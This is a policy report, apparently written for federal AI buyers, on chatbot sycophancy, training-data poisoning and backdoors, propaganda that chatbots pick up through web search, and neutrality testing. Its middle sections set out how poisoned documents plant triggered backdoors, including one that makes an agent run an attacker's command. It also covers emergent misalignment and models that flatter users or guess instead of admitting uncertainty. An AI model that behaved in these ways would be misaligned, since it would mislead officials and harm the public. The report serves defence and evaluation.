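Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, ran one of the largest recent pushback tests in October. They put 200 items to eight models, including Grok-4.3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3-Flash, and pressed each model three times to accept an answer or position. For the main test, they switched off extended reasoning, the step-by-step working a model can do before answering. The table shows the share of conversations in which a model that did not agree at the start agreed at the end.

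| What the user pushed | Models that gave way |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer that one lookup would expose | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, refuted by one clue | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, refuted only by combining 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

Models almost never abandoned an easily checked fact when a user disagreed. On the hardest puzzles, they gave in to the user in 3.5 per cent of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5 per cent when they could not. Most apparent flattery on hard questions therefore comes from models that don't have an answer and follow a user who sounds certain. This is less sycophantic than abandoning a known answer, but an official using the model still gets a wrong answer.

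Extended reasoning removed this problem in the two models that researchers tested at the highest reasoning setting. Neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.6-Luna adopted a wrong answer to a reasoning question in roughly 1,200 conversations, so an agency should find out which setting its staff will get. On personal choices, the extra reasoning helped Claude but made almost no difference to GPT-5.6-Luna.

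The type of pressure hardly mattered. Plain repetition worked slightly better than appeals to authority or emotion, and 84 per cent of the final concessions first appeared after the first push. An employee may therefore sway the chatbot just by mentioning a preferred answer once.

Grok did well on the questions without a correct answer. Grok-4.3 endorsed the user's side of a contested policy in only 0.4 per cent of conversations, compared with 51.4 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also had the lowest rate of the eight models on personal choices, at 38.6 per cent, while Gemini-3-Flash endorsed nearly all of them. A model can resist a user's opinion without being politically even-handed. Grok was weaker on the hardest puzzles, none of which it could solve reliably. GSA reviewed an earlier Grok, so the comparison is loose, but nothing in these results suggests that Grok is unusually sycophantic.

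The study has limits for a federal buyer. It tested eight models without system prompts, in scripted English conversations, and did not include the strongest models now on sale. The 77 per cent figure also needs careful interpretation, because endorsing a sensible personal choice does the user no harm and would not meet Li and colleagues' third condition.

Results in English may not carry over to other languages. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, ran a forced-choice test on six open models in 38 languages. In well-resourced languages such as Spanish and Chinese, the models chose the agreeing reply 21 to 37 per cent of the time. In languages almost absent from the usual training material, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, they did so 35 to 57 per cent of the time. The gap was about as wide for dangerous subjects as for harmless ones.

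Confusion may explain part of that rise, since a model that understood nothing would pick the agreeing reply about half the time. But several models passed 70 per cent on dangerous subjects in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which is harder to explain by confusion. All the models were small, with at most 24 billion parameters. An agency whose chatbot answers the public would be sensible to test it in every language it will use.

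A more basic objection is that researchers seldom check their measures against human judgement. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed the main approaches and found that none measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. They suggest a plainer term, such as "agreeableness bias", for results without such a check. They also warn that tests based on a user's biography can misclassify ordinary personalisation as sycophancy.

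Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues asked three people to label a sample of replies without seeing the automatic judges' verdicts. On the 120 replies where both judges had agreed, the majority label matched theirs 118 times. This confirms that the judges can detect when a model has adopted the user's position, but it doesn't show whether the model was wrong to do so. On an official task, only someone who knows the work can decide that. Asking ordinary users would not settle it, because people tend to like sycophantic answers.

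### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) describes the updated model as "overly flattering and agreeable". OpenAI said that May that its usual tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good before the release, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among the checks it used to decide whether to release the update, and it went ahead because the other results were good.

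A trial that measures whether users like a model is poor at detecting flattery. OpenAI also said that the update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra training signal. These users rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest in this situation, because a user with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it.

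Outside researchers were not much better prepared to measure a failure like this one. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* notes that earlier studies had covered only factual questions in a single turn. The updated GPT-4o might have passed a test of whether it kept correct factual answers when users pushed back, since a model can do that and still call a terrible business plan brilliant.

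OpenAI released and withdrew this update in less than the seven days that GSA's clause now allows for reporting such a change, so an agency that relied on the notice might have learned of the update only after it was withdrawn. An agency that ran a short sycophancy test every night might have noticed it sooner.

### What agreeable answers do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments, with 1,604 participants in all, on how sycophantic advice affects judgement. In the first, 804 people each read about a personal dispute and imagined being the party most readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI's answer, which either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the majority. Those who read the affirming answer rated themselves 62 per cent more in the right and were 28 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

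In the second experiment, 800 people had an eight-round conversation with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. One version of the chatbot was designed to be about as sycophantic as leading commercial models, and the other was designed not to be. The effects were in the same direction as in the first experiment but smaller. People who had used the sycophantic version felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. That version was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain these effects.

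Participants in both experiments rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on judgement varied little with participants' personality or attitudes to AI. That is discouraging for an agency that hopes to solve the problem through training, although the researchers did not test this.

These are effects on what people said immediately afterwards, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. A reasoning experiment had a more objective outcome. According to Dewey Labs' *why does ai always agree with you*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton had 557 people do a reasoning task with the help of different AI assistants. Of those with an unbiased assistant, 29.5 per cent found the correct answer, compared with 5.9 per cent of those with a sycophantic one. People who used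 standard ChatGPT failed at about the same rate as those whose assistant was told to be sycophantic.

The Dewey Labs experiment shows that an assistant can keep people from finding an answer just by going along with their first idea. Dewey Labs goes further and concludes that ChatGPT's default behaviour is "functionally identical" to that of a bot designed to mislead, but one task is too little evidence for that, and the default has changed many times since. Yang, Zehr and colleagues cite other studies in which sycophantic models misled novices at problem-solving and made people overconfident and more extreme in their attitudes.

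### A legal memo, an intelligence estimate and a benefits decision

An agency lawyer who believes that a statute permits a new programme may ask a chatbot for a memo on whether it does. The model should argue one side if she wants a brief for that side, but if she wants advice, she needs to hear that the statute may not permit the programme. The answer often depends on combining a definition, two exceptions and a later amendment, much like the puzzles on which models most often followed the user. A colleague who reviews the memo may find every citation accurate and still miss an exception that the model left out. The lawyer can reduce the risk by asking the question without stating her view and having the model check each provision separately.

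An intelligence analyst often needs a figure that nobody can know exactly, such as how many missiles a country has hidden, and may ask a chatbot whether an estimate sounds right. In tests by Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 never endorsed a figure of this kind, but Gemini-3-Flash did so in 35.6 per cent of conversations. If two analysts favour 40 and 90 missiles and the same chatbot agrees with each, both will become more confident. Their supervisor may also count the chatbot's agreement as a second opinion, when it only repeats the analyst's own estimate.

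In a benefits office, sycophancy can harm someone who never sees the conversation. Suppose a caseworker suspects that an applicant has hidden income and asks a chatbot to review the file, and the response describes the file as suspicious. OMB's rules rely partly on human oversight to catch mistakes, but that safeguard is weaker than it looks if the response merely reflects the caseworker's suspicion, because the caseworker and the chatbot no longer provide independent checks on each other.

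The applicant may also get the flattering answer. Someone distressed after losing a job might tell a public chatbot that the deadline surely doesn't apply to them. If the chatbot wrongly agrees, they could lose months of benefits. Ibrahim and colleagues found that when users expressed sadness, the accuracy gap between warm models and the originals widened to nearly 12 percentage points, more than with any other cue they tested.

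All of this is inference from other settings. The participants were members of the public dealing with personal disputes or a puzzle, and none of the studies followed officials at work. Officials have training, supervisors and written rules that might protect them, but they also have heavy caseloads and good reason to welcome a quick confirmation. The experiments can't show which influence is stronger, or how often a sycophantic answer would survive review and change a decision.

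An agency could test how chatbots affect caseworkers' decisions at modest cost. It could give a few hundred caseworkers the same closed cases, whose correct outcomes it knows, and have them write down a first view of each. It would randomly assign each caseworker to use an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot set up to challenge their first view, or no chatbot. The agency would measure how often each group reached the correct outcome, how confident they were, and how often a supervisor caught the errors. Because the cases are closed, no applicant would be at risk.

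## Can biased or manipulated training data corrupt a model, and can a buyer tell?

Biased or manipulated data can corrupt a model, and in one large experiment 250 documents were enough. A buyer can use ordinary tests to find some of the damage, such as a political slant that appears when the user switches language. A fault that appears only when a request contains a particular phrase is much harder to find, and a buyer who has only the finished model will probably miss it.

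People use "data poisoning" loosely to describe several problems. The table separates four ways bad data can reach a user's answer. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

| Route | What happens | Who could cause it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant in ordinary data | The model learns the slant of whatever text is plentiful online | Possibly nobody on purpose, or a government that controls its press | Usually until the developer trains a new model |
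| Poisoned pretraining data | Someone plants text online and developers collect it | Anyone who can publish or comment on web pages | The life of the model, unless later training weakens it |
| Bad fine-tuning data | A small set of examples teaches a harmful habit | A data contractor, the vendor, a reseller or the agency itself | Until someone retrains the model or returns to an earlier copy |
| False material found while answering | The chatbot searches the web and repeats a false page | Anyone who can get a page into the search results | As long as the search returns that page |

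### Slant in ordinary data

A model can pick up a political slant without anyone trying to give it one. Governments that control their press publish a lot of free text, other websites copy it, and developers collect it with the rest of the web.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, measured how much Chinese state-controlled news reaches training data. They searched CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web pages, for long passages matching about 730,000 news articles that the state had scripted or approved. More than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched. This was 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of the dataset, and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

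To test whether such text changes a model, they further pretrained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen little Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original almost 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese. Unscripted state-controlled media articles on similar topics and from similar dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web text. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted articles rejected the description and cited China's "people's democracy".

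Outsiders can't alter a commercial model's training data, so Waight and colleagues compared its answers in two languages. Nine people rated pairs of answers to the same question without knowing which language each came from. The researchers report that these raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The pattern persisted when the team repeated the work on newer models.

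These comparisons also have an innocent explanation, since people who write in Chinese may simply be more favourable to China. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone. The Llama experiment is the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but it used an old, small model.

The problem may be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched a large web dataset for articles from outlets classed as state media and found that these articles made up as much as 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur text. An agency that uses a chatbot to summarise Uyghur sources or answer questions in Uyghur is relying on a model that may have learned much of its Uyghur from a government's account of events.

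A buyer can test for this slant without the vendor's help. Testers ask the same political questions in several languages, translate the answers, and have people compare them without being told the original language. Removing the slant is harder than measuring it, because removing the influence of particular training documents tends to damage the rest of the model.

### Planting text for developers to collect

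An attacker may want a narrower effect, called a backdoor. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the attacker chose.

Researchers used to assume that to corrupt a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, often put at 0.1 per cent. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below. An attacker would need more documents for a larger model, so size seemed to offer some protection.

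Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

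The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but it is far less serious than sabotage. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it right after pretraining, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior.

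An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Multiplying their estimates of 3.4, 71.9 and 5.5 per cent gives about 0.13 per cent. An attacker would therefore need to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned ones, which software can do. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them and used one open developer's filters, so the odds for a commercial model could be quite different.

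They then checked whether such comments would change a finished model. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short exchanges favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the exchanges made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, the preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points in the largest model and 18.6 in the smallest. After instruction training on clean data, 2.6 points of the increase remained in the largest model and 7.4 in the smallest.

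Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, got a nearly opposite and less reassuring result with a different kind of poison. They tried to make an agent download and run an attacker's script. Their poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note on a software fix, and stated as fact that a certain trigger called for a certain command. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data containing 0.1 per cent poison, then put each through three stages of clean training to make it a working agent.

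One trigger was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on Anthropic's computers. The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every prompt. The largest agent produced the malicious command at least once on 92.7 per cent of prompts, the middle one on 51.9 per cent and the smallest on 13.1 per cent. The largest agent did so on 10.5 per cent of prompts when the trigger was a string of rare characters.

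Clean training mostly removed Graf and colleagues' poison from larger models, while Hu and colleagues' poison worked better as models grew. The most likely reason is that the two poisons taught different kinds of behaviour. Graf and colleagues' poison taught a general preference between two companies, which affects many answers, so later training can easily disturb it. Hu and colleagues' poison taught a rule about one rare situation, which later training may never include and so never correct. The 32 tries also raise Hu and colleagues' figures, though an attacker whose trigger keeps recurring would get many tries too.

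The dangerous backdoor also took many more poisoned documents than the one that produced gibberish. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents. With 2,500, the rare-character trigger worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, and that result comes from a single training run. It would therefore be wrong to say that 250 documents are enough to take over a government agent. At the odds Graf and colleagues reported, an attacker relying on comments would need nearly 400 million pages to place 500,000 documents.

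A state could publish its own pages instead. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that one pro-Russian network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, which shows that publishing enough pages is feasible. Those articles spread propaganda, but there is no sign that they carried triggers. Researchers planted all the backdoors described here in models they had trained themselves. Their experiments show that the method works, but not whether anyone has used it on a product that agencies buy.

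### Fine-tuning on a bad set of examples

Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than pretraining data, and fewer people can influence what they contain. Those people include contractors who write examples and anyone who publishes a modified copy of an open-weight model for others to download.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

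*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack that poisoned 90 of 4,500 refusal examples, or 2 per cent. The backdoor then worked on more than 90 per cent of harmful requests with the trigger, while the model behaved normally on nearly all those without it. Later preference training on clean data disabled the backdoor. The same type of training had almost no effect on the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents, perhaps because it taught refusal of harmful requests and had nothing to do with folder paths. A vendor's assurance that it trains for safety after pretraining is therefore some evidence that the first kind of backdoor has been disabled, but little evidence that the second has.

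The person running the fine-tuning may see nothing unusual. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers ran 161 fine-tunings to plant a hidden tool call in a small agent. Near the minimum number of poisoned examples needed, the backdoor took hold in some runs and not others by chance, and the training loss, the error figure engineers watch during training, did not show which runs were affected.

Fine-tuning can also go wrong without an attacker. Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on risky financial data. After fine-tuning, its share of misaligned answers on a general test rose from zero to 40.7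 per cent, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

An agency could conceivably corrupt a model with its own files. Suppose a purchasing office fine-tunes Heron, the imaginary chatbot, on ten years of its records, and many of them show officers splitting large orders to avoid a competition. Heron might learn only to split orders, or it might become less honest in general. None of these studies used government files, and training data with a few bad examples among many good ones may do no harm.

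The size of the effect is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the usual misalignment score shifts substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to grade the same answers. The score also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, so a model that gives confused answers can appear malicious. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varied from question to question. An agency that fine-tunes a model should therefore run the same broad set of questions before and after, with the same grader, and have someone read the answers that changed. This comparison is inexpensive and doesn't require the original training data.

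### Propaganda in search results

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so false claims on a web page can reach users within days without passing through the model's training data.

The best-known case is the Pravda network, about 150 to 190 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, warned that the sites seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported on an audit carried out the next month by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. According to infoDOCKET (2025), the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55 per cent of answers, debunked it in 48.22 per cent and gave no real answer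 in the rest.

Later audits produced very different figures. The table includes a study by the think tank Demos, as reported in InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026); the Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026); and two academic studies, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) and *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026).

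| Audit | What testers asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 34% of answers repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims, some famous and some obscure | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation | About 17% supported or amplified them |
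| GDI, October 2026 | Claims that mainstream media had barely covered | About 70% repeated the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and from news about Ukraine | Under 10% matched the Kremlin's account |

Alyukov and colleagues disputed the idea of grooming. They collected 416 answers from four chatbots and found that 34 cited a Pravda site, almost all in reply to very specific questions that closely matched a Pravda story. The researchers blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so that a search finds only the propaganda. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, for using obscure prompts meant to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

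Greene and Shapiro's study is by far the largest, with nearly 90,000 answers from five models. The answers to ordinary questions about Ukraine presented the Kremlin's account even less often, and more than half of those that did also cast doubt on it.

GDI's 70 per cent does not contradict Greene and Shapiro's lower figures, because GDI asked only about data voids and counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it added a warning. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral Large, a French model, in 48 per cent. That is about 20 and 34 per cent of all their answers on contested claims. These shares are still well above Greene and Shapiro's, which supports the view that the danger lies in data voids.

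GDI asked the models, among other things, whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. GDI asked Mistral eight times and got four kinds of answer, from "no evidence" to a flat statement that the village had fallen. The Russian reports dated from July 2026, about a month before the models answered. Developers need months to train and release a model, so the models almost certainly found the claim by searching rather than in their training data.

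For general federal use, the low figures are probably the better guide, because most employees ask about well-covered subjects. But an intelligence analyst asking about one village, or a consular officer checking a rumour from a small town, is often asking about a data void, a subject with little reliable coverage. Tests that draw questions only from the national news would understate the risk for these users.

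Blocking known propaganda sites does not reliably keep their claims out of a model's answers. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 of 34 to one. But about as many answers agreed with the false claim as before, presumably because other sites carried it too. *SWARM* (2026) is a collection of 2,183 search results in nine languages that trained readers labelled by hand. There, too, a blocklist missed most of the results that supported Russian propaganda, since mainstream sites also carried it. The best language model at spotting such results scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 means finding them all with no false alarms.

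### What the poisoning claim about Grok could mean

Reviewers told The Wall Street Journal that Grok was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, which the newspaper defined as bad data that "corrupts the underlying data sets". Tests of a finished chatbot do not examine those data sets, so the reviewers probably measured something else. They have not published their tests, so any account of what they measured is inference.

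The most likely candidate is material that Grok retrieves. Lawfare notes that Musk marketed Grok as having real-time access to data from X, where anyone can post. Reviewers could have planted false posts, or given several models the same mock search results, and counted how often each model repeated the falsehood. There is little other evidence for this reading. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, Grok-2 supported false claims in 3.8 per cent of its answers in Switzerland, compared with 13.5 per cent for Gemini. But the audit tested an older Grok, and the claims came from websites, not posts on X. Other chatbots also retrieve propaganda. Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users access to Russian outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

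Reviewers may instead have put false material in the prompt, such as a report with invented figures, to see whether Grok questioned it. A model that accepts whatever it reads would do badly on this test, but that failure is closer to sycophancy than to data poisoning.

A third possibility is that they fine-tuned Grok and its rivals on the same bad examples and compared the damage. This would best fit the technical meaning of the term, but xAI or a cloud company would have had to let them fine-tune Grok, and no public account mentions that.

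The phrase might also reflect a judgement about how xAI gathers data, which the Pentagon's AI office had reportedly found hard to trace. xAI's privacy policy lets it use people's prompts and Grok's answers to develop and improve its service, so a coordinated group of users might be able to influence a later model. However, reviewers would learn how xAI gathers data from documents, and the Journal's sources spoke of testing.

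Commentators have interpreted the claim differently. Senator Warren's office treated it as a sign that Grok would expose the military to cyberattacks by US adversaries. Futurism described a process in which new information leads a model to corrupt its original training data, but a chatbot that reads a false post does not change the text it was trained on.

The right remedy depends on the meaning. If Grok trusts false posts too readily, an agency can turn off Grok's access to X. If Grok is unusually easy to corrupt by fine-tuning, an agency that never fine-tunes it faces little risk. If the problem is xAI's data collection, the agency can't fix it by changing its own configuration.

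GSA could test the most likely meaning fairly easily. Its staff could give Heron and a rival the same 500 questions, each with ten search results, and replace some of the results with pages that make the same false claim.

| False pages among the ten | Heron repeats the claim | Rival repeats the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 60% | 30% |

In this invented example, Heron is clearly more susceptible to false material. The top row lets testers separate the effect of the planted pages from mistakes the models would have made anyway. Testers would also need questions for which one false page is the only source, as in a data void.

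### Why ordinary tests miss a hidden trigger

Suppose GSA tests Heron with 10,000 questions, and Heron has a backdoor whose trigger occurs in one in a million ordinary requests. The test has about a 1 percent chance of including the trigger. If a million employees then make ten requests a day each, they will set off the backdoor about ten times a day.

The poisoning does not show in the other results. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

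A tester could try to guess the trigger, but a near miss may give no sign that the guess was close. Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled their trigger, and the models nearly always behaved normally. Triggers made of ordinary text are easier to find by chance because many different inputs can set them off. Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked just as well on folder paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. Testers who ran an agent on realistic copies of their own systems, including plausible names and paths, would have some chance of setting off a trigger aimed at their agency. Souly and colleagues say that finding backdoors in a finished model needs more research.

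### Looking inside the model

Someone with access to a model's internals can study its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of directions in those numbers that is associated with misaligned behaviour. When researchers blocked these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, and the answers became more coherent. When they added the same pattern to an untouched model, it began to misbehave.

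Repairing a model after the damage seems harder. *Activation Steering* describes an attempt to push the fine-tuned Llama model's activations towards honesty while it answered. The better of two methods cut the model's share of misaligned answers from 40.7 to 20.8 per cent.

These results are promising for a developer, who can monitor a model during fine-tuning, but a buyer is in a much weaker position. The researchers knew which model they had corrupted and could compare it with a clean copy, whereas a buyer has one model and does not know whether it is corrupted. The researchers were also looking for broad misbehaviour, and a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered may leave much less evidence. This kind of inspection also requires the model's weights, which vendors of closed models do not hand over. NIST's model-testing office could perhaps inspect a model on the vendor's premises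 under its existing voluntary agreements.

Software can guard against a corrupted agent without knowing the trigger, because the agent must eventually issue a command, which can be checked before it runs. *SilentCall* recommends that a quick classifier check every tool call and send the suspicious ones to a slower model that considers the context. In the researchers' test, the classifier sent 42.9 per cent of calls to the slower model. That would be expensive in a busy office, although everyday traffic may contain fewer suspicious calls. This protection doesn't work for a chatbot that only writes text, because slanted text contains no command to block.

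### Records of where the data came from

Training data records can help when questions fail to reveal a problem. If investigators discover a poisoned document, a vendor with good records can check whether any of its models learned from it. Records can also show how much of the Chinese or Uyghur text came from state media, whether the developer trained on users' conversations, and what it filtered out. The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, say they removed the Pravda network and other sanctioned sites from their training data and know of nobody who did so before.

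Blocking a list of websites is not enough, though. Only 12 per cent of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state articles came from a known government or news site. The rest were copies on other sites, which a filter based on site names would have let through. A poisoned comment can likewise appear on a reputable page. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare copies of a page over time to see what strangers have added. Even then, a filter that caught 99 per cent of half a million poisoned documents would miss 5,000.

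Buyers of Grok have almost no information with which to judge its training data. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on how much they disclose about their models, and its first 20 indicators concern data. Its *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI zero on all 20. The company had not said how it acquires data, which public datasets it uses, how it filters them, or which languages and kinds of website they contain. These scores don't show that the data is bad, but an agency can't rule out a problem without more disclosure.

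A perfect score would not rule out poisoning either. The index gives credit for a breakdown such as 40 per cent social media, 30 per cent code and 20 per cent news, rounded to one significant figure. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest model made up less than two millionths of its training data, so they would not change the rounded figures. Such a breakdown is therefore almost useless for finding a backdoor, though it helps in judging slant, where the share of each source matters.

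The indicator most relevant to backdoors is whether anyone financially independent of the developer has direct access to the training data. That person could search the full text for a suspicious command, or for a backdoor trigger found in another model. xAI did not name anyone with this access.

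## How are truthfulness and political neutrality tested?

Executive Order 14319 requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. Testers can measure truthfulness with questions that have known answers. No such answers exist for neutrality, so testers usually compare how a model treats people on opposite sides of a dispute.

### Wrong answers and admitted ignorance

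The order also requires models to acknowledge uncertainty, which an ordinary accuracy score doesn't measure. Suppose GSA puts 1,000 hard factual questions to the imaginary chatbot Heron and a rival.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 600 | 320 | 80 | 80% |
| Rival | 450 | 110 | 440 | 20% |

The guessing rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. For Heron, that is 320 out of 400. Heron answers more questions correctly than its rival, but it also gives about three times as many wrong answers, and an official who reads one has no easy way to tell that it is wrong.

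Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares models, built a test called AA-Omniscience. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and its main score deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. The company argued that without this penalty, developers have an incentive to make models attempt every question. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

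The table gives autumn 2026 guessing rates, which the company calls "hallucination rates". The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers. The September figure comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the others from its posts *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate | Month |
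|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 51% | September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | November |

Buyers can't assume that an update makes a model more candid. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which guessed 92 per cent of the time, but GPT-6.2 Astra did somewhat worse than GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon also did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, which guessed only 4 per cent of the time.

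A low guessing rate alone is not enough either. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that few offices would want, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 1 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67 per cent.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, doubted that the government could enforce truthfulness, arguing that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual. The guessing rates suggest that this is overstated. Gemini 4 Carbon avoided a wrong answer on about nine in ten of the questions it couldn't get right, so it must have some usable signal of when it is likely to be wrong. Hickok's claim that models can sound plausible while being wrong is better supported.

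General knowledge questions show little about how a model would handle an agency's work, but the agency could easily write its own test. It could give the model one of its manuals, ask 100 questions that the manual answers and 100 that it doesn't, and count how often the model invents an answer to a question in the second set.

### One pair of prompts, step by step

Developers often test neutrality with the paired prompts that OMB's memo mentions. The tester picks a contested policy and writes two requests that differ only in their politics. For example, the tester asks Heron for a one-page memo in favour of a higher federal minimum wage and for another against it. The tester sends each request in a new conversation so that the first answer cannot affect the second.

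Suppose Heron writes four confident paragraphs for the increase and cites two studies. Against it, Heron writes five bullet points, cites nothing, and opens with a reminder that low-paid workers are struggling. A grader then compares the two memos on three points:

- Help: Heron wrote both memos and refused neither, so it passes.
- Quality: one memo has evidence and developed arguments and the other has neither, so Heron fails.
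- The other side's view: only the memo against the increase mentions it, so Heron fails again. Caveats in both memos, or in neither, would have been even.

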